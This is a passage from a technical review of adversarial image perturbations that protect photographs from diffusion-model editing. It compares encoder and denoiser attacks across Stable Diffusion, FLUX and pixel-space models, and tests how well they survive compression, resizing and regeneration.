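| Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.88 | 12.76 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.63 | 6.10 |
| SDXL | 0.86 | 3.95 |
| SDXL with EQ-VAE | 0.87 | 3.91 |
| Average | 0.78 | 6.46 |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that the mean output weakens perturbations, so they built VOID around the variance. But Xue and colleagues saw latent values change up to ten times as much as pixel values.

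Both can be true, because they measure size differently. Suppose that K refers to ordinary Euclidean length and that a perturbation changes all 786,432 colour values by ε. Its length is then ε√786,432. If the latent moves by K times this length, and the movement is spread over 16,384 values, each value changes by about

K × ε × √(786,432/16,384) = K × ε × √48 ≈ 6.9 Kε

For Stable Diffusion 1, with K = 0.67, each latent value typically changes by about 4.7ε. The value that changes most can easily change by twice that, which gives roughly the factor of ten that Xue and colleagues report. The total length of the change shrinks in the latent, but it is spread over 48 times fewer values, so the change per value grows. For an edit, the change per value matters more than the total length, because the editor adds noise of a fixed size to each value.

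The calculation also assumes that both studies scaled the latents the same way. If only one study had divided the latents by their standard deviation, the figures would not be comparable.

Another of Qiu and colleagues' own measurements suggests that perturbations move the mean a long way. With earlier protections, the cosine similarity between the original and perturbed latents averaged about 0.65. For two latents of equal length, this corresponds to a shift of

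√(2 − 2 × 0.65) ≈ 0.84

times that length. The budget was 8/255, which is only about 6 per cent of a colour value in the middle of the range. So the pixels changed by a few per cent of their size and the latent by most of its own length. Qiu and colleagues emphasise that the perturbed latent is still recognisably related to the original, which is also true.

They also have evidence that the denoising network can recover the original content. They took the latents of protected pictures, ran the diffusion process backwards to get the matching noise, and then denoised it with neutral prompts such as "image". They could recover something close to the clean picture and, separately, something close to the perturbation across the 24 earlier protections. This agrees with Xue and colleagues' view that the denoising network is the sturdier part.

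The high sensitivity of the variance output doesn't settle the dispute, because PhotoGuard, AdvDM and Zhang and colleagues' attacks don't aim at it.

### Encoder attacks against transformer editors

Most of these experiments used Stable Diffusion. Diff-PGD hardly disguised faces in Shen and colleagues' tests of FLUX.1 Kontext, which might suggest that the older protections are useless against transformer editors.

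Grebe and colleagues tested this for encoder attacks when they evaluated VETO. They adapted PhotoGuard's encoder attack and EditShield to the encoders of FLUX.2 and FIBO Edit, and ran them for 100 steps, the same number as VETO and DeContext. They used their own benchmark, 300 edits from AnyEdit and 300 from EditBench. The AnyEdit edits add, remove or replace objects or change the tone or background, and the EditBench edits change the background, style or weather.

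For each method, the table gives the percentage of edits that succeeded at the perturbation budget that best balanced protection and visibility. The LPIPS between the original and perturbed photograph is in brackets. Lower is better for both.

| Editor and test set | Unprotected | PhotoGuard | EditShield | DeContext | VETO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2, AnyEdit | 78.7 | 10.0 (0.39) | 10.7 (0.25) | 24.3 (0.30) | 2.7 (0.12) |
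| FLUX.2, EditBench | 70.0 | 20.0 (0.31) | 14.0 (0.25) | 25.7 (0.30) | 2.3 (0.11) |
| FLUX.2, same scene | 78.7 | 18.0 (0.23) | 6.0 (0.18) | 20.7 (0.23) | 0.7 (0.06) |
| FLUX.2, new scene | 83.3 | 6.0 (0.22) | 5.3 (0.16) | 42.0 (0.21) | 6.0 (0.05) |
| FIBO Edit, AnyEdit | 57.0 | 33.3 (0.41) | 18.7 (0.56) | 9.0 (0.28) | 13.3 (0.24) |
| FIBO Edit, EditBench | 70.7 | 50.0 (0.43) | 33.7 (0.61) | 18.7 (0.34) | 17.7 (0.42) |
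| FIBO Edit, same scene | 67.3 | 35.3 (0.37) | 10.7 (0.55) | 5.3 (0.25) | 5.3 (0.27) |
| FIBO Edit, new scene | 48.7 | 28.0 (0.37) | 24.7 (0.51) | 25.3 (0.23) | 14.7 (0.24) |

Encoder attacks work on FLUX.2. On AnyEdit, PhotoGuard cut the edit success rate from 78.67 to 10.00 per cent, and human raters judged 9.33 per cent of the edits successful. Both encoder attacks stopped more edits than DeContext on all four FLUX.2 test sets, although DeContext would probably have done better with its usual 800 steps.

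But the encoder attacks damage the photograph more. PhotoGuard needed an LPIPS of 0.39 for its result on AnyEdit, whereas VETO reduced the success rate to 2.67 per cent at an LPIPS of 0.12. The gap is clearer when all methods have the same perturbation limit, 4/255 on FLUX.2 and 12/255 on FIBO Edit.

| Editor and test set | PhotoGuard | EditShield | DeContext | VETO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2, AnyEdit | 64.3 | 32.3 | 55.7 | 2.7 |
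| FLUX.2, EditBench | 49.0 | 27.0 | 43.0 | 2.3 |
| FLUX.2, same scene | 58.0 | 26.0 | 58.7 | 0.7 |
| FLUX.2, new scene | 38.7 | 23.3 | 66.0 | 6.0 |
| FIBO Edit, AnyEdit | 46.3 | 40.7 | 9.0 | 9.7 |
| FIBO Edit, EditBench | 62.3 | 60.7 | 29.7 | 26.7 |
| FIBO Edit, same scene | 56.0 | 52.7 | 10.0 | 5.3 |
| FIBO Edit, new scene | 35.3 | 46.7 | 29.3 | 14.7 |

On AnyEdit with FLUX.2, EditShield and VETO had the same budget and almost the same LPIPS (0.11 and 0.12), but the editor succeeded with 32.3 per cent of the pictures that EditShield protected and 2.7 per cent of those that VETO protected. At this budget, the choice of objective makes a large difference, as Zhang and colleagues had found for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

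The methods ranked in a similar order in a smaller test on FLUX.2, which used 40 photographs from another benchmark, GEditBench. The success rate was 75.0 per cent without protection, 32.5 with DeContext, 15.0 with PhotoGuard, 7.5 with EditShield and 2.5 with VETO. The budget was again chosen separately for each method.

The encoder attacks were much weaker on FIBO Edit. Even at 32/255, half of the EditBench edits still succeeded against PhotoGuard, and EditShield's perturbations were very visible. Grebe and colleagues suggest that the written description of the photograph, which FIBO Edit receives as part of its prompt, may help the editor find source details. A misleading latent doesn't change that description. But FIBO Edit also has a different autoencoder and transformer, and their comparison doesn't separate these possible causes. The older protections remain effective on one transformer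 editor and do poorly on another, so these results don't support a general claim about transformers.

### The encoder's share in an attention attack

VETO's success shows that attention is a good objective, but the perturbation still has to reach the attention layers through the encoder. Grebe and colleagues' comparison of gradient routes doesn't separate the two, because the gradients through the canvas and through the reference are

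g_canvas = (1 − t) Jᵀ ∇_canvas L

g_reference = Jᵀ ∇_reference L

Both routes contain the encoder's Jacobian J. Switching between them changes which tokens guide the search, but the search still involves the encoder.

Abdel Magid and colleagues made edits fail in Kontext by forcing the attention onto an unperturbed reference, so an edit can fail without a wrong latent. Their interventions don't show how far a perturbation must shift the latent to disturb attention that much.

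VETO's transfer to other models gives an indirect hint about which stage fails. Grebe and colleagues built perturbations for a compressed version of FLUX.2 [dev] and used them unchanged on FLUX.2 Klein, a smaller model that isn't derived from it. The success rate on Klein fell from 70.0 to 4.3 per cent, almost as low as the 3.3 per cent on the original target. The FLUX.2 models share an autoencoder but not a denoising network, so the shared latent shift may cause most of the drop.

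An attack transferred between the FLUX.2 models, but when Zhang and colleagues moved a U-Net attack from Stable Diffusion 2.1 to 1.5, a similar encoder wasn't enough for it to transfer. The FLUX.2 models may have learned similar attention patterns because one company trained them for the same task. If so, the transfer is weak evidence about the encoder's role.

A direct test would bypass the encoder and perturb the reference tokens themselves, limiting the shift to the size VETO causes through the pixels. If random shifts of that size made edits fail just as often, the encoder's amplification would explain most of the effect. If edits failed only when the shift's direction was chosen using the attention objective, the transformer's own sensitivity would explain much of it. Repeating the test with progressively smaller shifts would show how much amplification the attack needs from the encoder.

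## Encoder attacks against other latent spaces, pixel-space models and processed images

Pixel-space models have no encoder, so attacking them is another way to test how much of the weakness lies in the encoder. *Pixel is a Barrier* (Xue and Chen, 2024) ran the same kind of attack on latent and pixel-space models, and it worked only on the latent models.

### The same attack without an encoder

Xue and Chen used AdvDM's objective, the error in the noise estimate. For pixel-space models they left out the encoder and kept everything else:

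maximise the average of ‖n − n_θ(x_t, t)‖² over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where x_t = α_t(x + δ) + σ_t n

The pixel-space models were Guided Diffusion, which Rombach and colleagues had compared with their latent model under the name ADM, and two stages of DeepFloyd IF, a text-to-image cascade. Stage I generates a 64×64 pixel picture, and stage II enlarges it to 256×256. Xue and Chen edited the perturbed pictures with SDEdit and measured the FID between the edits and real pictures, so a higher FID means a more successful attack.

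| Model | Works on | FID, no perturbation | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Latents | 44 | 114 | 178 | 225 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Latents | 45 | 113 | 179 | 226 |
| DiT-XL | Latents | 131 | 167 | 186 | 220 |
| Guided Diffusion | Pixels | 109 | 109 | 110 | 110 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage I | Pixels | 186 | 187 | 188 | 188 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage II | Pixels | 85 | 87 | 82 | 86 |

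Only the changes within a row are meaningful, because the models worked at different resolutions and some edited different pictures. At 8/255, the FID of Stable Diffusion 1.5's edits rose from 45 to 179. No pixel-space model's FID moved by more than three points at any budget. DiT-XL is a transformer, so the damage to latent models isn't limited to U-Nets.

Xue and Chen attribute the difference to the encoder, which magnifies the perturbation. A pixel-space network receives the perturbation at its original size, mixed with the kind of noise it is trained to remove.

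I think there is also a simpler reason. A latent edit can fail even if the network predicts the noise perfectly, because the encoder's error still reaches the decoder. A pixel-space model with perfect predictions returns x + δ, which looks almost identical to x, so its edit can fail only if the network magnifies the perturbation. The experiment shows that this objective doesn't make pixel-space networks magnify perturbations, but not that the denoising network in a latent model is any weaker.

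The result for stage II of DeepFloyd IF is less convincing than the other two. That network also receives the 64-pixel version of the picture, which the attack did not change, and this clean copy could guide the edit back to the right content.

Xue and Chen also tried PhotoGuard's diffusion attack and a targeted denoiser attack on pixel-space models, again without success. But all of these attacks were developed for latent models, so they may have failed only because they were unsuited to pixel-space models.

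### An attack made for pixel-space models

Shih, Peng and colleagues, in *Pixel Is Not A Barrier*, a paper from the 2025 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, chose a different objective. Their attack, AtkPDM, ignores the noise estimate and disturbs the features in the middle of the U-Net, where the network's picture of the content is most compressed. It adds noise to the original and the perturbed photograph, runs both through the network and maximises the distance between the two sets of features. Shih and colleagues treat each set as a normal distribution, with mean μ and covariance Σ for the original and μ′ and Σ′ for the perturbed picture. The squared distance is

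W² = ‖μ − μ′‖² + trace(Σ + Σ′ − 2(Σ′^½ Σ Σ′^½)^½)

For a single feature with spreads s and s′, this reduces to (μ − μ′)² + (s − s′)², so the attack scores well if it shifts the features, changes how much they vary, or both. A reimplementation has to choose how to draw the noise, because the paper's text uses the same noise for both photographs while its pseudocode draws it separately for each. With separate draws, some of the distance would come from the noise alone.

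After each attack step, AtkPDM adjusts the picture until the features an image classifier extracts from it are close enough to those of the original. It sets no fixed limit on how much each pixel can change. A second version, AtkPDM+, searches for the perturbation in the latent space of Stable Diffusion 1.5's autoencoder and decodes the result. The target model has no autoencoder, so AtkPDM+ borrows this one, only to make the perturbation look more natural.

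The tests used three small models that generate churches, cats or celebrity faces at 256 pixels, with 30 pictures for each model. The main figure in each cell is the LPIPS between the edits of the perturbed and original photographs, so higher is better for the attacker. The figure in brackets is the LPIPS between the two photographs, where lower means the perturbation is less visible.

| Perturbation | Churches | Cats | Faces |
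|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the prediction error | 0.17 (0.73) | 0.10 (0.65) | 0.02 (0.64) |
| Lowering the prediction error | 0.23 (0.67) | 0.18 (0.80) | 0.08 (0.91) |
| AtkPDM | 0.40 (0.26) | 0.39 (0.29) | 0.40 (0.36) |
| AtkPDM+ | 0.33 (0.13) | 0.18 (0.09) | 0.24 (0.12) |

The older objectives badly damaged the photographs and still hardly changed the edits of faces, which agrees with Xue and Chen. AtkPDM damaged the photographs much less and changed the edits much more. AtkPDM+ was far less visible but somewhat weaker, and on cats it changed the edits no more than the older method of lowering the prediction error.

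The new method also keeps the perturbation inconspicuous in a new way, so the table alone doesn't prove that the objective made the difference. Shih and colleagues confirmed that it did with a further test on churches, in which they gave the old objective the same autoencoder and visibility limit as AtkPDM+. Both perturbed images then had an LPIPS distance of 0.13 from the original photograph, but the edits changed by 0.08 with the old objective and by 0.33 with the new one.

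### What remains of the first claim

Shih and colleagues reproduced on other models the finding that attacks on the noise estimate fail without an encoder. The broader claim that pixel-space diffusion prevents attacks has not held up, because a U-Net can predict noise well on a perturbed image at one step and still have disturbed features that spoil the whole edit.

Latent models nevertheless seem easier to attack. When Shih and colleagues ran AtkPDM on latent models as well, the edits for churches changed by 0.74, compared with 0.40 in the pixel-space model, although the perturbations were about equally visible. For cats the figures were 0.72 and 0.39, and for faces 0.78 and 0.40. They took the settings for the latent tests from earlier work, so a different editing setup may explain some of the gap. They concede that their attack on pixel-space models doesn't yet match the visual quality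 of attacks on latent ones.

The two papers test different pixel-space models. Shih and colleagues attacked small models that take no prompt, and used SDEdit with noise up to step 500. Their results don't show whether AtkPDM would disrupt DeepFloyd IF, with a prompt pulling the edit towards a particular result. Even on the small models, AtkPDM took about five minutes and 24 GB of memory per picture.

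The results also don't automatically carry over to newer designs. The transformer in Li and He's *Back to Basics* (2025) has no narrow middle section like a U-Net's, so an attacker would have to choose another layer for AtkPDM's objective. The argument about a perfect denoiser still applies, because the model has no decoder that could enlarge a small error after denoising. But the transformer could magnify the perturbation, and we can't infer how readily it does so from experiments on U-Nets.

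### What a different autoencoder changes

Encoder attacks are more effective against some latent editors than others. In Grebe and colleagues' tests, PhotoGuard and EditShield stopped most edits on FLUX.2 but were much weaker on FIBO Edit. The two editors differ in latent size, number of channels and how they read the source photograph.

Latent size probably points the wrong way. For an encoder with sensitivity constant K and a latent of N values, the calculation that reconciled Qiu and colleagues with Xue and colleagues gives a typical change per value of

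K × ε × √(786,432/N)

The square root is 2.4 for FLUX.2 and 4 for FIBO Edit, whose latent is smaller. If K were the same for both, each value in FIBO Edit's latent would move about 1.6 times as far. The attacker can also adjust 16 colour values for every latent value in FIBO Edit, compared with 6 in FLUX.2. Both differences should make FIBO Edit the easier target. Its encoder may have a much smaller K, perhaps because it was built for video, but that would result from training rather than from the size of its latent.

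The number of latent channels doesn't by itself determine how well an encoder attack works either. In *BlurGuard*, Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025) ran PhotoGuard's encoder attack directly on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, which both have 16 latent channels. After several kinds of processing meant to remove the perturbation, edits of the protected images still differed from edits of the unprotected ones by an LPIPS of 0.45 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 0.28 on FLUX.1-dev. The two models also have different denoising networks, which may contribute to the gap.

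Grebe and colleagues themselves suggested that the explanation was the written description in FIBO Edit's prompt, which a misleading latent leaves intact. DeContext and VETO also leave the description intact, yet both stopped more edits on FIBO Edit than PhotoGuard did, so the description can't protect an edit from every kind of interference. It may compensate for a misleading latent but help less when the transformer's attention is disturbed.

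The comparison can't separate these three differences. One could vary the detail in FIBO Edit's description while keeping the perturbed photograph the same. If the edits failed more often with a vaguer description, Grebe and colleagues would be right about the description's role. Measuring how far each encoder's latent moves under the same perturbation budget would test the autoencoder separately.

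### Transfer from one encoder to another

A perturbation made for one encoder works on every model that uses the same encoder, at least as far as the latent. The latent E(x + δ) is the same in all of them, and only what the denoising network makes of it can differ. For a related encoder E′, let h = E′ − E be the difference between the two. The shift in its latent is then

Δ′ = Δ + h(x + δ) − h(x)

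If developers fine-tune an encoder only slightly, h is small and Δ′ stays close to Δ. If they train a new encoder with a different number of channels, the subtraction is undefined, and transfer depends on whether both encoders are sensitive to similar patterns.

*On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* tests closely related encoders. The table shows how well edits match the prompt after an encoder attack, so lower scores mean more damage. Rows show the model used to build the attack, and columns show the model that did the editing.

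| Built on | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | InstructPix2Pix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 34.09 | 33.82 | 30.60 | 33.94 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 34.11 | 33.82 | 30.65 | 33.94 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 34.09 | 33.84 | 30.62 | 33.93 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 33.96 | 34.07 | 31.24 | 33.94 |
| Random noise | 34.05 | 34.18 | 31.77 | 33.98 |
| No perturbation | 34.54 | 34.74 | 32.03 | 34.45 |

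The first three rows are almost identical, so it made no difference which Stable Diffusion model supplied the encoder. The best evidence is the column for Stable Diffusion 2.1, where the attack did clearly more damage than random noise whether it was built on version 1.4, 1.5 or 2.1. In most columns the attack was hardly stronger than noise, so the matching scores there tell us less, because ineffective attacks would also score the same.

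Transfer between versions 1 and 2 is unequal only when the objective depends on the denoising network. The U-Net attack transferred well from version 1.5 to 2.1 but poorly in the other direction. An objective computed just before the decoder showed the same pattern. It comes after all the denoising steps, so its gradient also passes through the denoising network. The attack built with this objective on version 1.5 lowered the prompt match on version 2.1 from 32.0 to 29.5, but the one built on version 2.1 left version 1.5 at 34.1, about the same as random noise did.

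The encoder results were equal in both directions, so there is no sign that the autoencoder became more vulnerable. If version 2.1 has new defects, as the paper infers, they are therefore in the denoising network.

Kim and colleagues tested whether perturbations transfer to less closely related encoders. They built perturbations on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has four latent channels, and used them on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev. They also built perturbations directly on those two models. The FIDs below compare edits of protected and unprotected photographs after processing, and a higher FID means more protection remains.

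| Perturbation | Stable Diffusion 3.5, transferred | Stable Diffusion 3.5, built directly | FLUX.1-dev, transferred | FLUX.1-dev, built directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, encoder attack | 113 | 122 | 73 | 80 |
| AdvDM | 98 | 116 | 72 | 83 |
| Mist | 120 | 119 | 64 | 84 |
| Score distillation | 102 | 119 | 59 | 82 |
| BlurGuard | 118 | 125 | 74 | 85 |

The results are compatible with good transfer but don't establish it. PhotoGuard lost only about nine points when transferred to Stable Diffusion 3.5 and eight when transferred to FLUX.1-dev. But Kim and colleagues don't report results for random noise on these models, and processing a photograph can change its edits even without any perturbation. If processing alone gave an FID of 60 on FLUX.1-dev, the transferred attacks would have had almost no effect, and the direct attacks little more.

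Qiu and colleagues' VOID lost far more of its effect between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the FLUX editors. However, it depends on a noisy variance output, so it may transfer less well than an attack on the mean.

Kim and colleagues also tried perturbations from Stable Diffusion on SimSwap, which swaps faces without diffusion. BlurGuard changed the face swaps by an average LPIPS of only 0.03, so they must have looked almost the same as without the perturbations. Kim and colleagues nevertheless describe its performance as strong, and it did have the highest FID of the methods tested.

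### Could an encoder learn to resist?

The operator of an editing service who wants to edit protected photographs has a reason to train a more stable encoder. One could adapt the adversarial training that Mądry and colleagues used for classifiers. The autoencoder would then learn to return the clean photograph even for the worst perturbation within the budget:

minimise over E and D the average of [max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖D(E(x + δ)) − x‖²]

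Every training step would contain its own PGD search, so training would take several times as long. It could also make reconstruction less accurate. Suppose the encoder ignores a perturbation and gives x and x + δ the same latent, so the decoder returns the same picture for both. If x and x + δ differ by 16 levels at every pixel, that picture must differ from at least one of them by an average of at least 8 levels per pixel.

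This needn't harm ordinary photographs, because training can confine the error to the perturbed version. The harm arises when both versions are plausible photographs. Film grain, skin pores and woven cloth can all make neighbouring pixels differ by 16 levels, and an encoder that treats such differences as an attack will smooth them away. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder may preserve little fine detail anyway, but users of FLUX.1's more accurate one would be more likely to notice the smoothing.

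Training the autoencoder for other kinds of stability may not help. EQ-VAE retrains an autoencoder so that scaling or rotating a picture scales or rotates its latent in the same way. Qiu and colleagues found that this left the sensitivity of SDXL's encoder almost unchanged. Li and colleagues' variance-expansion loss makes only the decoder more tolerant.

A new encoder also has to produce latents that the existing denoising network can use. If the robust encoder arranges its latent space differently, the operator must retrain the denoising network too, which takes far more computation than training the autoencoder.

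### Compression, resizing and regeneration

An editor can often weaken the perturbation without changing the model, because photographs are compressed and resized anyway. Xue and Chen measured how much protection remains afterwards. The next table gives the FID between edits and clean pictures for two perturbations with a budget of 16/255. An unprotected photograph scores 166, so a score closer to 166 means less protection.

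| Processing before the edit | PhotoGuard, encoder attack | AdvDM, denoiser attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 375 | 297 |
| JPEG compression | 359 | 296 |
| Cropping and resizing | 295 | 210 |
| Filtering | 266 | 243 |
| Regeneration with a latent model | 385 | 300 |
| Regeneration with Guided Diffusion | 220 | 200 |

Subtracting 166 makes the two attacks easier to compare, and neither was consistently more durable. Cropping and resizing left PhotoGuard with 62 per cent of its original effect and AdvDM with 34 per cent. Filtering left them with 48 and 59 per cent respectively. Regeneration with Guided Diffusion, which adds a little noise to the photograph and removes it again, left each with 26 per cent.

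Regeneration with a latent model didn't help at all, which is to be expected because the photograph has to pass through the same kind of encoder that the perturbation was made to mislead. Pixel-space models avoid the encoder, and stronger ones worked better. With DeepFloyd IF, the FID of edits protected by AdvDM fell to 161, slightly below that of unprotected photographs. Xue and Chen report that this was the most effective treatment for all the protections they tested. AtkPDM shows that pixel-space models can be attacked too, so owners might eventually be able to disrupt this kind of regeneration, but Shih and colleagues tested their perturbations only against JPEG and cropping.

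JPEG compression had almost no effect in Xue and Chen's test, although other researchers describe it as a serious threat to protection. Part of the disagreement may come from FID, which also rises when compression damages a photograph. In *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models*, for example, the FID for the U-Net attack rose from 206 to 235 after JPEG compression, which would suggest a stronger attack. But the edits matched their prompts slightly better than before, with a score of 30.8 instead of 29.9.

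Resizing was far more effective by that measure. Random resizing and padding raised the prompt match to 33.8, recovering four fifths of the drop from 34.7. The edits still differed from the unprotected ones pixel by pixel, but resizing and padding also shift the picture's content, so this comparison would find differences even if the attack no longer had any effect.

The same problem affects a surprising result for AtkPDM+. Cropping the perturbed images increased the change in their edits from an LPIPS of 0.33 to 0.42, and JPEG compression increased it to 0.36. Shih and colleagues say that these treatments make the attack more effective. But there are no figures for a cropped, unperturbed photograph, so some or all of the first increase could come from the cropping itself. The test does make it unlikely that either treatment removes the attack entirely.

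### Perturbations made to survive processing

*DCT-Shield* (2025) builds JPEG compression into an encoder attack. JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of some step. If the step is 10, strengths of 21 and 24 both become 20, so a perturbation that changed 21 to 24 is lost. DCT-Shield instead changes the rounded strengths, by up to one full step each, searching for the changes that most disturb the latent. Compression at the same or a higher quality uses steps that are no larger, so most of the perturbation survives, but stronger compression can still remove it.

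In a test with 150 photographs on InstructPix2Pix, DCT-Shield was slightly less visible than PhotoGuard, with an LPIPS of 0.27 from the original compared with 0.28. It changed the edits by 0.684, compared with 0.679 for PhotoGuard. Human raters gave DCT-Shield 4.35 for protection and PhotoGuard 4.16. PhotoGuard did better on the FID of the edits, at 337 to 316. The two are about equal on unprocessed photographs, as expected of two encoder attacks.

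DCT-Shield's advantage appears after compression. At JPEG qualities from 65 to 95, edits of photographs it protected differed more from edits of the unprotected originals than with the other methods. Its protection also survived cropping and resizing better. After filtering, it scored best on LPIPS and another similarity measure but not on FID. The example of its JPEG resistance uses a version that changes only the picture's brightness and is set for stronger compression than in the main test, so the visibility score of 0.27 doesn't apply to it.

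DCT-Shield also did well against inpainting, again without using the denoising network. On 56 portraits and other photographs, it changed the edits by an LPIPS of 0.55, compared with 0.52 for DiffusionGuard, a denoiser attack designed for inpainting, and 0.51 for PhotoGuard. DiffusionGuard was slightly better at stopping the edits from matching the prompt.

A perturbation made to survive JPEG compression isn't especially resistant to regeneration, and an owner can't foresee how an editor will process the image. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of protective perturbations, points out that owners can't revise a perturbation after publishing the image. It also finds that most protections have been tested mainly against opponents who adapt little or not at all.

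BlurGuard aims to resist many treatments at once. Kim and colleagues observed that ordinary perturbations contain far more fine-grained variation than natural photographs do. The excess is hard to see but easy for a filter or a diffusion model to recognise as noise. BlurGuard therefore blurs the perturbation, by a different amount in each region of the picture:

x_adv = x + Σ_r M_r ⊙ G(δ; s_r)

M_r is a mask for region r, ⊙ multiplies values position by position, and G blurs the perturbation δ with strength s_r. A smooth sky might need a strong blur, while grass can hide finer noise. BlurGuard then runs PhotoGuard's encoder attack with an added penalty,

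max over b of |ln(P_b(x_adv)/P_b(x))|

where P_b is the energy of the picture in frequency band b. Doubling the energy in any one band gives a penalty of 0.69, even if that band contributes very little to the picture as a whole. This stops the search from hiding its changes in the finest detail.

Kim and colleagues assumed that an editor tries seven treatments, including JPEG compression and regeneration with a pixel-space model, and keeps the best result for each picture. They edited 80 photographs with Stable Diffusion 1.4.

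| Perturbation | Edit FID, unprocessed | Edit FID, best treatment | LPIPS from the original photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, encoder attack | 202 | 92 | 0.34 |
| AdvDM | 256 | 98 | 0.36 |
| Mist | 234 | 91 | 0.35 |
| Score distillation | 189 | 91 | 0.30 |
| BlurGuard | 116 | 108 | 0.21 |

Kim and colleagues emphasise that BlurGuard keeps 93 per cent of its effect after treatment, while the others keep at most 48 per cent. This comparison overstates BlurGuard's advantage, because its effect on unprocessed photographs was much smaller to begin with, the weakest of the five. It was the strongest after treatment, but it led AdvDM by 10 points rather than by a factor of two. It also achieved this with a less visible perturbation, which is the more persuasive advantage.

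The FIDs after treatment reflect real protection. In one of Kim and colleagues' further tests, a perturbation with a budget of only 4/255 scored 29 after treatment, so the treatments alone can account for at most about 29 of the 92 points that PhotoGuard kept.

BlurGuard led by more on other tasks. After treatment, it scored 163 on inpainted portraits, compared with 134 for the next best method. On InstructPix2Pix, it scored 138, compared with 124. Its inpainting protection weakened when the editor used mask shapes the owner hadn't anticipated. Its FID fell from 141 to 90, although DiffusionGuard's fell further, from 134 to 61.

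Blurring can also be combined with other objectives. Adding it to Mist, which attacks both the encoder and the denoising network, raised the FID after processing from 91 to 138, compared with BlurGuard's usual 108. The perturbation was about as visible as Mist's original, with an LPIPS of 0.33. Adding it to AdvDM, which attacks only the denoising network's prediction, raised the FID by less than four points. An encoder objective is thus still useful on processed photographs, provided the perturbation isn't mostly detail that processing removes.
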